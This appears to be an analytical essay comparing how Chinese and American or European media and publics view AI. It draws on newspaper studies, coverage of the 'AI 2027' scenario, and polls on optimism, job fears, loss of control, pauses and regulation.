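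The loser's nationality may also have affected the tone of coverage. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in all three games. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites a censorship notice that forbade every website to livestream the match. Chinese outlets could welcome a machine's victory over a Korean in 2016, much as they could report freely on American accidents ten years later. The calm tone of the 2016 coverage is therefore weak evidence of a general Chinese attitude to AI.

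Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared how the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portrayed China and the United States in their AI news. The study describes past coverage and doesn't include the mainland press. The South China Morning Post is an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong owned by Alibaba, one of China's main developers of AI models.

Other studies do include Chinese newspapers. *AI anxiety?*, by Wang, Downey and Yang, compares nine newspapers from Britain, China and India using topic modelling, in which software groups words that often appear together. This method can separate business news from stories about research, but it is much worse at identifying whether an article about job loss is meant to alarm or reassure readers.

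*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI*, a 2025 study, makes a fairer comparison because it looked for the same set of hopes and fears in British, American, Chinese and Indian newspapers. The set comes from Cave and Dihal, who pair each hope with a fear, such as the hope for a life of ease with the fear of becoming obsolete. British and American papers concentrated more on risks such as job loss than Chinese and Indian papers did, according to a summary of the study. The study links the differences to each country's political and economic stakes in AI.

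The study's result for India helps in interpreting its result for China. Indian newspapers face political pressure, but no propaganda department tells them how to guide public opinion. If they also write less about AI's risks than British papers do, censorship is probably not the whole explanation for the Chinese coverage. Editors in both countries may expect AI to help their economies catch up. The study can't show how much each cause contributes, and it predates the summer of 2026, when Chinese newspapers wrote much more about loss of control.

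### What American and European media write about

Two large studies from 2025 provide a baseline for Western coverage. The first, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. China supplied 549 of them (1.3%), and many of these were presumably written for foreigners, since they were in English. The study reports its results by region, and 86% of the articles from Asia came from India, Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines, so its figures for Asia show very little about China.

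The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list and sort the harms in each article. It found harms in 16,312 articles. About half of these mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control and AI that works against human interests. The share was 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. These percentages leave out articles in which the model found no harm, and about 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample mentioned an existential risk.

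Even 7.24% may be slightly too high. The researchers' instructions to the model mistakenly defined existential threats as unequal access to AI. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead, because in a test it found 95% of the harms that human readers had called existential. But a quarter of the harms it put in the category didn't belong there. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower the figure to roughly 6%.

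The other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the same period but only six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It includes no Chinese outlets, and again all the articles are in English. The table gives the share of articles on AI's harms that mentioned each type of risk, and one article can mention several types.

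| Type of risk | United States | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Misuse by malicious people | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% |

Another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. It includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and AI that might escape human control. The same three researchers, studying the same years with the same model, found "existential" risks in 6.7% of North American articles. If a Chinese newspaper wrote about loss of control in 12% of its articles on AI's harms, that share would look unusually high compared with 6.7% but unusually low compared with 20.0%.

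American coverage also differs by political leaning, which the average doesn't show. Within the system-failure category, right-leaning outlets focused on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that don't work well enough. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned misuse most often, in 43.1% of their articles, but some of these were about people using AI to push left-wing views. An American conservative and a Chinese internet regulator may both complain about AI and "harmful content" but mean nearly opposite things.

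Both studies could use only free articles, so they largely exclude subscription newspapers. Separate research on those newspapers found similar results. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that their tone was cautious and that they were more interested in present uses than in speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

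Western media may still be positive about AI overall. In Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, the media monitoring company Carma reports that 57% of 12,000 articles from around the world in 2025 were positive. Company chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets, and in most of them the coverage expressed more excitement about AI than the public did. Carma sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding that companies misjudge their audiences. If the result is right, news coverage is a poor guide to public opinion in many countries besides China.

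### The same scenario in two countries

"AI 2027" allows a closer match, because journalists in both countries were writing about the same text in the same week.

In the United States, the New York Times covered the scenario on the day it came out, April 3, 2025. Its technology columnist Kevin Roose had talked to the team in Berkeley. He took the forecast seriously but wasn't convinced that AI with superhuman programming skills would automatically pick up the other abilities it needed. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said the forecast didn't seem grounded in scientific evidence.

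AI Era's article also gave space to critics, but it summarised a document, whereas Roose interviewed the team and an outside expert. The Paper, probably the closest Chinese equivalent of a general newspaper in this case, reprinted AI Era's summary. Counting both newspapers' articles as "general news coverage" would hide that only Roose's involved original reporting.

The scenario then reached much further into American politics. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. A week later, Douthat published an interview with Vice President J.D. Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

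Neither study of the Chinese reception reports a remark like this from a Chinese politician. But Chinese leaders don't give long, unscripted interviews to newspaper columnists, so one of them may have read "AI 2027" without anyone outside the government hearing about it. The difference shows more about how politicians in the two countries talk to the press than about what they read.

American critics then examined the forecast in detail. A physicist who writes as "titotal" criticized its mathematics in June 2025, arguing that one of its growth curves would reach infinity within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting abilities. The team accepted some of the corrections. In the New Yorker, Joshua Rothman contrasted the scenario with the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. Users on Zhihu also questioned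 the forecast's assumptions, but did not produce a comparable review of the model. This may be partly because the team answered questions in English, on websites that its American critics already used.

Rivalry between the United States and China affected both discussions. Vance saw China as a reason to doubt that America could stop, while many Zhihu users objected to how the scenario portrayed China.

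Most Americans have probably never heard of the "AI 2027" scenario either. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours made a YouTube film about it that drew millions of views, but many of the viewers must live outside America. Even 5 million different American viewers would be only about 1.5% of the population, though that is still a much larger share than Duff's estimate implies for China.

### "Where are China's A.I. doomers?"

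Western outlets often describe China as a country without fear of AI. The best-known example is a March 2026 New York Times headline, "Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?" A doomer is usually someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but the Americans at the start of the article are Hollywood filmmakers and writers who feared that Seedance 2.0 would make their jobs obsolete. The article contrasts them with proud Chinese users, though near the end it reports Chinese worries about copyright, deepfakes and jobs that are much like Hollywood's.

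That last part has its own subheading, "Concerns About A.I. Are Growing", but it is easily left out when people share the article. On the day the article appeared, a blogger quoted its opening under the title *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), which turned the newspaper's question into a statement. The blogger had long regarded AI doom as a fantasy and wasn't surprised.

The article also leaves out the Chinese experts who come closest to being doomers, such as Andrew Yao, who had spoken of existential risks nine months earlier. Nor does it mention the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several of the country's leading AI figures set up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs the most advanced AI. In a 2024 article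 for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan had already described a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI discussed safety. The views of this small, well-connected group are good evidence against the headline, but they don't show that the wider Chinese public shares the group's fears.

Reporters can also find worried people more easily in America. The New York Times notes that China doesn't permit independent labour unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI in the West, and that Chinese state media have compared concerns about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. An American who fears AI can join a union or a nonprofit like MIRI, and journalists can call either for a quote. A taxi driver in Wuhan may be just as worried about driverless cars, but he has no independent organisation to speak for him.

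This contrast continued after the break-ins. According to Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, which summarises a later New York Times report, the incidents increased anxiety in the United States, while China has generally viewed AI as manageable. "China" here could mean the government, companies or the public, and their views may differ. Xi had called for measures against loss of control that same summer. Chinese companies defend open models, which anyone can download and change, partly on the grounds that more people can then find security flaws, but they also have such models to promote.

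American writers who see AI as a contest between the two countries tell the story differently. According to the Hudson Institute commentary, Ke Jie's defeat was galvanising and the party leadership saw the future as "something to seize". The commentary also cites the ban on livestreaming the match, which suggests that officials were nervous too.

The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that constant talk of an AI "race" obscures how the Chinese state and society relate to the technology. It points to the party's idea of *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", which assumes that society is inherently unstable and that the authorities have to monitor and sometimes suppress it. Officials who think this way can have serious fears about AI without mentioning extinction, as the minister of state security's September essay showed.

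## Why do surveys find people in China so optimistic about AI?

In most international polls, people in China are more optimistic about AI than people almost anywhere else. They expect it to save them time and help the economy. But nearly half of internet users there are afraid that AI could eliminate their job, about the same share as in the United States. The best-supported explanation for the optimism is that many people already find AI useful. Fear of falling behind probably makes them more eager to use it, though nobody has measured by how much.

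### The main polls

The figures of 69% for China and 35% for the United States come from the most quoted poll, a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. The researchers questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 per country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI from a Stanford University institute. Online surveys like this one tend to include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, but the researchers say the differences between countries remain when they control for age and education.

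The AI Index relies more on a poll by the company Ipsos, which asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025, whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026) reports that more than 85% of respondents in China agreed, compared with less than 45% in the United States. China apparently wasn't one of the 30 countries. Ipsos supplied China's 2025 results to Stanford separately, and the AI Index chapter doesn't give the number of respondents there. It reports that agreement in China rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but that figure confusingly appears in a sentence about European countries that are less optimistic than parts of Asia.

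The wording may explain much of the difference between 69% and 85%. "Risks" suggests accidents and fraud, while "drawbacks" could include a monthly fee. Ipsos also asked about products and services, which probably made people think of apps they had chosen to use. In both polls, China and the United States still differ by more than 30 points.

Enthusiasm was still high a year later. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, 83% of people in China said they were excited about AI, as did 76% in Indonesia and 36% in Australia, according to Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026). In China, 77% expected that more use of AI would improve the economy, compared with 65% in India.

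### Using AI without always trusting it

In the same 2026 poll, 79% of people in China said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway. No other country in the region had a higher share, and Ipsos concludes that use is running ahead of trust.

The statement combines two things, however, and only people who use AI can agree with it. In Australia 52% agreed, probably because fewer people there use AI rather than because they trust it more, since 67% of Australians are nervous about it. The 79% therefore partly measures how common AI use has become in China.

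The words "not always" also make the Ipsos statement easy to agree with. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) describes Wei's four-year-old son, who asks the chatbot Doubao for videos about black holes. Wei, a former CCTV correspondent, stops inaccurate videos and explains that they may not be reliable, but lets the boy continue within limits. A parent like this could truthfully agree with the statement and also say that AI does more good than harm.

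Other polls find high trust in China. Wei cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In the KPMG study, 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output and share relevant information with it at work, as Qian notes. If Ipsos had asked the same people, at least 52% of them would have had to hold both views:

73% + 79% − 100% = 52%

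Most of them presumably trust AI about as far as they trust a weather forecast.

### Fear for one's job

Americans and Chinese people give much more similar answers when the question is about their own work. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 47% of adult internet users in China and 45% in the United States agreed strongly or somewhat with the statement "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my ..." The company surveyed 2,500 Americans in March 2025 and 1,000 people in China that June, so the two-point difference is within the margin of error.

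| Statement | China | United States | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% | KPMG and Melbourne |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | Over 85% | Under 45% | Ipsos, 2025 |
| I trust AI | 87% | 32% | Edelman |
| I am afraid AI could someday eliminate my job | 47% | 45% | S&P Global |

The difference between the two countries reverses with age, which the averages don't show. Only 9% of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that they were afraid, compared with 22% of Americans of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, 55% in China agreed at least somewhat, compared with 35% in the United States. Wei's column attributes the calm of young Chinese people to their better economic outlook and job prospects. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the youth unemployment rate of nearly 17% that Qian cites.

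Chinese polls have produced quite different numbers. In one by Tencent's survey unit and Fudan University, 54.3% worried that AI would take their job, according to China News Service's *AI会不会抢走工作？* (2026) ("Will AI take people's jobs?"). Wei cites another, of more than 7,000 people, in which concern about job displacement fell from 60.5% to 39.44% in 2025. The most common concern in that poll, named by 45.79%, was that people who rely too much on AI will lose their own abilities. Respondents seem to have chosen from a list of risks, and someone who picked "losing my abilities" may be just as worried about work as before, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people feel safer in their jobs.

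Reporters have found many workers in China who are worried about AI. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off, along with about 160 colleagues. Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu, gets extra work helping to train a translation model, but says pay in the industry has fallen by more than half over the years. Most of the workers interviewed for The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), a reprint from the Straits Times, also felt some anxiety. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, so these interviews are better evidence of what the worry is like than of how common it is.

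A person can be optimistic about AI and still fear that it will take jobs. Ipsos found in 2026 that people in China were more positive about what AI would mean for their own work than for the labour market as a whole. An accountant, for example, may like having AI do her spreadsheets but expect many other accountants to lose their jobs, and sometimes wonder whether she will lose hers too.

In late October 2026, Wong's *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security* (2026) reported that anxiety over automation was quickly overtaking environmental priorities in Chinese public opinion. No Chinese poll with that result seems to have been published, so the claim is unsupported so far. Eight days before Wong's article, Chapman University had released a survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's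 *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). People may have mistaken the American result for a Chinese one as the story spread, but that is a guess.

### Testing the usual explanations

In its September video, Xinhua first attributed the optimism to AI's usefulness in everyday life. The polls support this fairly well. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of people in China expected AI to help them get things done in less time, compared with 56% globally. In the KPMG study, more than 80% of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with 58% globally. S&P Global found that the share of Chinese internet users with generative AI tools had risen by 23 points in a year.

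People who already like AI are quicker to try it, which could explain some of this. Usefulness doesn't make people calm, either. In the Tencent and Fudan poll, skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety, and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. South Korea saw almost the same rise in use as China, and 74% of people there are excited about AI, but only 14% expect it to improve the job market and 55% expect it to worsen it. Everyday benefits can explain why people welcome AI, but not why people in China are also relatively hopeful about its effects on society.

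Xinhua's second suggestion, stronger legal safeguards, is difficult to test. The most relevant survey question is from 2025, when Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but the AI Index gives results for 30 countries and not for China. At first glance, these results fit the explanation. Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%) had the highest trust and are among the most optimistic countries, while the United States had the lowest, at 31%.

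The pattern is weaker for worry. Singaporeans trusted their government most, but 58% of them were nervous about AI in 2026. Only 32% of people in Japan trusted theirs, and Japan had relatively low levels of both nervousness and excitement. There are also signs that people in China find the safeguards for workers too weak. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes online comments lamenting that labour law doesn't punish employers more severely. In November 2025, even Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, acknowledged that AI was eliminating jobs faster and that the law had to catch up. Two months later, the labour ministry promised official documents on AI and employment. People may trust the government to keep AI under control without expecting it to protect their jobs.

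National pride exists, as the reaction to Seedance 2.0 showed. According to S&P Global, DeepSeek and Doubao dominate the Chinese market, so a question about "AI" is largely a question about Chinese products. The 2025 Ipsos poll also took place a couple of months after DeepSeek's success, when pride was presumably high.

But optimism rose even more in Germany (12 points) and France (10 points) between 2022 and 2025, and neither country had a success like DeepSeek. People in Indonesia and Malaysia are nearly as excited as people in China, although their countries don't lead the world in AI. The United States has the strongest AI companies, yet Americans are among the most pessimistic. Pride probably raises the Chinese figures somewhat, but people can be optimistic without it, and having a lot to be proud of isn't enough to make them so. Pollsters could test the effect of pride by asking half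 of their respondents about Chinese AI and the other half about American AI.

Censorship could affect the answers in two ways. People may hide their doubts from pollsters, which is a problem for every question in these surveys. They may also have fewer doubts because they seldom come across criticism of AI. The second possibility fits the contrast between the general questions and the one about jobs. Most people depend on what they read and hear to judge AI's risks to society, but an office worker can see for herself that her company has bought new software and stopped hiring. If Chinese media made AI look better than it is, this should affect people's answers about society more than their answers about their own jobs, which is roughly what the polls show.

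That doesn't prove the explanation, because the same contrast would appear if people simply liked AI but worried about their income. And state media do cover job loss. China News Service, a state agency, published the Tencent and Fudan results under a headline about people's fear of being replaced. Indonesians are almost as excited about AI as people in China and have a much freer press, so a public can be this optimistic without Chinese levels of censorship, even if censorship contributes in China.

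Finally, Xinhua suggested that Chinese society is used to rapid change. Many people over 40 have seen new technology and higher incomes arrive together. Qian reports that the economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Someone who lived through that might reasonably expect AI to bring another boom, which is consistent with the finding that 77% think AI will improve the economy.

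Such memories can't easily explain why optimism rose after 2022, though, because China's growth has been slowing and the long housing slump has reduced household wealth. PBS reports that consumer spending has lagged partly because people worry about losing their jobs. If memories of growth made people confident, those aged 55 and over should be the calmest. But in the S&P Global poll, 55% of them are afraid for their jobs, compared with 47% of all respondents.

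### Boarding the last bus

Older people may also remember those who lost out during the same decades of growth. Qian's essay about that period gives them equal weight.

In 1992 China formally declared a turn to a market economy, and many state factories built for central planning lost money when they faced competition. By 1997, the government had decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was 减员增效, "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". The northeast suffered most. In 1957, Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, had produced all of China's lathes and tower cranes. By the late 1990s, 80% of the companies that made them had stopped production, and half of the district's 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs. The surrounding province of Liaoning was laying off nearly 1,700 workers a day. People began to call being laid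 off *xiagang* (下岗), "stepping down from the post".

In the south, the same reforms brought new work. Hong Kong investors set up more than 65,000 factories in the Pearl River Delta, which employed about six million people, and the region's population more than doubled in ten years. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were all founded between 1998 and 2000. In a popular song of 1999, the singer told listeners to put on new clothes, get a new haircut and relax with Windows 98.

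Qian's argument depends on this contrast. Since the change seemed inevitable, people could only hope to influence which side of it they ended up on. Qian argues that this taught Chinese society to believe that "the only permissible response to disruption" is to adapt as fast as possible. This is the fear of missing the last bus that Xiang Biao has described.

AI now looks like another transformation that nobody can stop, and it arrives in a weak job market. A worker who expects AI to destroy jobs therefore has more reason to learn it. She downloads the apps, pays for a course, and tells pollsters that she uses AI every day. Foreigners then read this as enthusiasm. Qian concludes that worried Americans watching China's AI boom may be seeing people like themselves rather than a rival.

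The Tencent and Fudan poll comes close to directly testing whether people mainly fear being left behind. If they do, they should worry more about colleagues who are better with AI than about AI itself. In the poll, 62.0% worried about such colleagues and 54.3% about AI itself. Skilled users were both more anxious and more confident, which also fits, since they might feel they have kept up so far but be unsure they can continue. Fei, the programmer who lost his job, told the Associated Press that even if AI ends in disaster, "you just have to use it as everyone else is using it". A designer quoted in the Straits Times report said he was worried and that the only way was to keep upgrading his skills.

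The poll has weaknesses. Many respondents must have had both fears, and the gap of 7.7 points isn't large. Skilled users might be anxious because programmers and designers use AI most and have the jobs most exposed to it. Tencent also develops AI products and benefits when people believe they must learn to use them.

The Ipsos data also raise a serious objection to Qian's argument. In the 2025 survey, China was one of the two most excited countries, but fewer than half of its respondents said AI made them nervous. If fear were behind much of China's enthusiasm, one would expect many people to be nervous, as in India, where 79% are excited and 63% nervous. Qian could reply that Ipsos asked whether AI products and services make people nervous, and that someone can be relaxed about a chatbot while dreading a younger colleague who uses it better. That is plausible, but it means the standard polls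 can't confirm the argument.

India is also hard to explain this way. It had no wave of layoffs like the one in Shenyang in the 1990s, yet heavy use and fear go together even more strongly there than in China. In India, 77% of internet users have taken up generative AI tools and 68% fear for their jobs. Strong competition for office jobs may be enough on its own to make anxious people adopt AI.

The age pattern is better evidence for the role of history. Chinese respondents aged 55 and over were in their mid-twenties or older when the mass layoffs began, and they are 20 points more likely than Americans of the same age to fear for their jobs. If about 200 of the 1,000 people in the Chinese sample were that old, the margin of error for the group would be around seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But older Chinese workers also differ from older Americans in schooling,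 pensions and chances of finding new work.

Comparing Shenyang with Shenzhen, the boomtown of the Pearl River Delta, would separate these causes better. People of the same age and education in the two cities have access to the same apps and national news, but their families remember the 1990s very differently. If Qian is right, people in Shenyang should be just as quick to learn AI but expect less good to come of it. If they are just as hopeful as people in Shenzhen, the layoffs probably have little to do with how people in China feel about AI today.

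## What do people in China think about loss of control, pauses and regulation?

Large majorities in Chinese polls want AI regulated, but only about a third of respondents have backed a six-month pause on developing it. In 2025, about three in ten people rated uncontrolled advanced AI as a serious threat to China, and a somewhat larger share rated it as a minor one. Of the three topics, pauses have the weakest evidence, because it dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from students and from people who already knew a lot about AI.

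### Seventeen threats to China

The threat ratings come from *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University. CISS surveyed adults in mainland China online in July and September 2025, matched the sample to the census by gender, age, region and urban or rural residence, and kept 2,000 valid responses.

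Respondents rated how much each of 17 challenges threatened China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). One of them was uncontrolled general AI or super AI becoming a reality. It scored 2.86, slightly below the middle of the scale, and came 13th. These are six of the 17:

| Threat | Rank | Average | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 1 | 3.60 | 59.7% | 13.0% |
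| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 5 | 3.21 | 42.0% | 25.7% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 7 | 3.05 | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Climate change | 9 | 3.01 | 32.1% | 30.6% |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 13 | 2.86 | 29.5% | 37.6% |
| Nuclear war | 16 | 2.66 | 24.6% | 45.1% |

The published percentages for each threat, including the people who weren't sure, add up to about 102.6%, so the true shares are probably a little smaller, about 28.8% instead of 29.5% for uncontrolled AI. The exact rank also means little, because the margin of error with 2,000 respondents is about 0.05 points and tensions on the Korean Peninsula came 14th with a score of 2.83.

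Uncontrolled AI ranked above nuclear war, but respondents probably considered both how bad each threat would be and how likely it is, and the world has avoided nuclear war for eighty years. The ranking therefore doesn't show that people in China would rather face a nuclear war than uncontrolled AI. Slightly more people gave the highest rating to nuclear war (8.7%) than to uncontrolled AI (8.1%). CISS asked about threats to China, so a respondent who thinks uncontrolled AI would mainly be an American problem could reasonably give it a low score.

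Poll respondents were more worried about AI in weapons than about AI escaping control, and more worried still about online manipulation. The minister of state security also put influence operations near the top of the risks in his 2026 essay. The poll came a year earlier, so the essay can't have influenced the responses, though the same news may have influenced both.

The earlier rounds of the survey don't show whether fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2023), with fieldwork in November 2022, listed nine threats, none of which was AI. The 2024 edition had one item on military uses of AI and one on the risks of civilian AI, but nothing specific on loss of control. Its 2,662 respondents were relatively concerned about military AI. That round used a four-point scale, so its averages aren't comparable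 with those of 2025.

The 2025 report says concern about AI in nuclear applications has risen notably. This is doubtful, since the closest question in 2024 was about military AI in general. The questionnaire did change between 2022 and 2024, as researchers at a leading Chinese think tank came to regard AI as a security threat worth asking about.

The number was much higher in a March 2024 poll by The Paper, where 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a report by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it isn't clear what The Paper meant by "loss of control".

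The wording alone could explain much of the gap between 63% and 29.5%. Almost anyone who has seen a chatbot make things up can agree that AI "might" get out of control someday, but it takes more worry to call this a high threat to the country. An editor could therefore make the public seem more or less worried by choosing which figure to put in a headline.

### What students at two elite universities feared

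In April 2024, Corvino and Li polled 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a few yuan. The students were as optimistic as the rest of the country seems to be. 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

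The students ranked AI with the wrong goals last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17.3% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.7% disagreed.

American adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. On the more direct question, Americans seemed more worried than the students. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 17% thought it very likely that AI could cause human extinction and another 27% somewhat likely. But fewer Americans thought extinction likely when Rethink Priorities asked about a set number of years, so these answers depend heavily on the question.

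Existential risk ranked much higher when the students compared the dangers of AI with one another. It got the second most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, which 26.6% put first. The two rankings are compatible, because a student might think that extinction is the worst thing AI could cause and still consider nuclear war far more likely to wipe out humanity.

Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people one day, while 32.6% did not. Tsinghua students, who said they were more familiar with AI, were less likely to expect this than Peking University students. Anyone who doubts that AI will become more intelligent than people has little reason to fear losing control to it. AI was far weaker in April 2024 than it is now, so some of the students have probably changed their minds.

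Support for regulation was the clearest result of the survey. Of the students surveyed, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, 6.0% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. If about 85% would also want the government to regulate food delivery or online games, the result reflects their view of government more than their view of AI.

Corvino and Li also asked students whether they agreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Of the students, 60.7% disagreed, 25.7% agreed and 13.6% were neutral or unsure. The statement is a prediction, so those who disagreed would not necessarily support a treaty. A student who thinks AI will be dangerous whatever governments do would also have disagreed.

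### A third in favour of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Beijing, used an anonymous online questionnaire to ask people in China what they thought of the letter. By April 4, 566 people from most of China's provinces had responded, and *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports the results.

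Respondents split into three groups of similar size. In total, 33.0% supported some kind of pause, with 27.4% wanting one on systems beyond GPT-4 and 5.65% wanting one on research into all large models. Another 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% didn't believe one would be effective. One respondent called the appeal "just a show".

People in the third group, who think a pause won't work, may be unconcerned about AI, or so concerned that a six-month pause seems pointless. If the poll had offered only "yes" and "no", they would have had to pick one, and either answer could have won a majority.

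Pausing work on models stronger than GPT-4 would also have set China back very little. No Chinese company had a model as strong as GPT-4 in early 2023, so the pause would mostly have held back OpenAI while its Chinese competitors caught up. A pause on all large models would have stopped the Chinese companies too, and only 32 of the 566 respondents chose that option. Nobody asked respondents whether the effect on China influenced their choice, but the difference in support fits the idea that people support a pause less when it would set their own country back more.

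The same 566 people supported rules in general much more than the pause. 90.8% said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in services to society, including 82.7% of those who opposed the pause. Among people who worked on large models themselves, 45.7% opposed the pause and 81.4% supported a mandatory framework. The framework's contents were not specified, which made it easy for developers to agree to.

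A year later, Corvino and Li asked their students about a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI systems. By then the open letter was old news. The table puts the Chinese results beside the American polls that Corvino and Li cite:

| Proposal | Who answered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation of AI | Chinese students, 2024 | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| Federal regulation of AI | US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 70% | 21% |
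| Six-month pause | Chinese students, 2024 | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| Six-month pause | Chinese online respondents, 2023 | 33.0% | 30.6% |
| Pause on some AI development | US adults, YouGov, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Pause on some AI development | US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% |

Americans also liked regulation better than a pause, but the drop was much smaller. In the Rethink Priorities results it was 19 percentage points. Among the Chinese students it was 50 points, so at least half of them must have backed regulation without backing the pause:

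85.3% − 35.2% = 50.1%

American support for regulation also depended on the details. In a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE in November 2022, 82% of American adults supported regulating AI. Two months later, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the government approves drugs and medical devices, and only 55% were in favour, with 41% against. The polls used different methods, but people can also support regulation in general and object to a specific agency.

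### Students aren't the public

The American figures cover adults in general, while the Chinese ones cover students at elite universities and a group in which 92% had heard of large AI models by April 2023. Comparing them directly could make the Chinese public seem more opposed to a pause than it is.

Elite students' views on AI can differ widely from the general public's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard, cites two American polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with that statement, and a year later about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. This roughly 30-point gap is larger than the 16- to 26-point gap between American adults and Chinese students on the pause. If Chinese students differ from the Chinese public as much as Harvard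 students differ from American voters, and in the same direction, the Chinese public might be about as open to a pause as Americans were.

In the 2023 survey in China, respondents in psychology, health care and the humanities were more favourable to a pause than those in AI and computer science. This suggests that people outside universities and technology companies might be more favourable still. However, they might never have thought about the question, and people who hear a proposal for the first time can give quite different answers depending on how the pollster describes it.

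No newer national poll on a pause seems to have come out in China. For regulation, there is now a much better comparison.

### The same question in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The 2,036 respondents in China had the highest average, 5.59, followed by Britain with 5.54 and the United States with 5.40. India had the lowest, 4.77.

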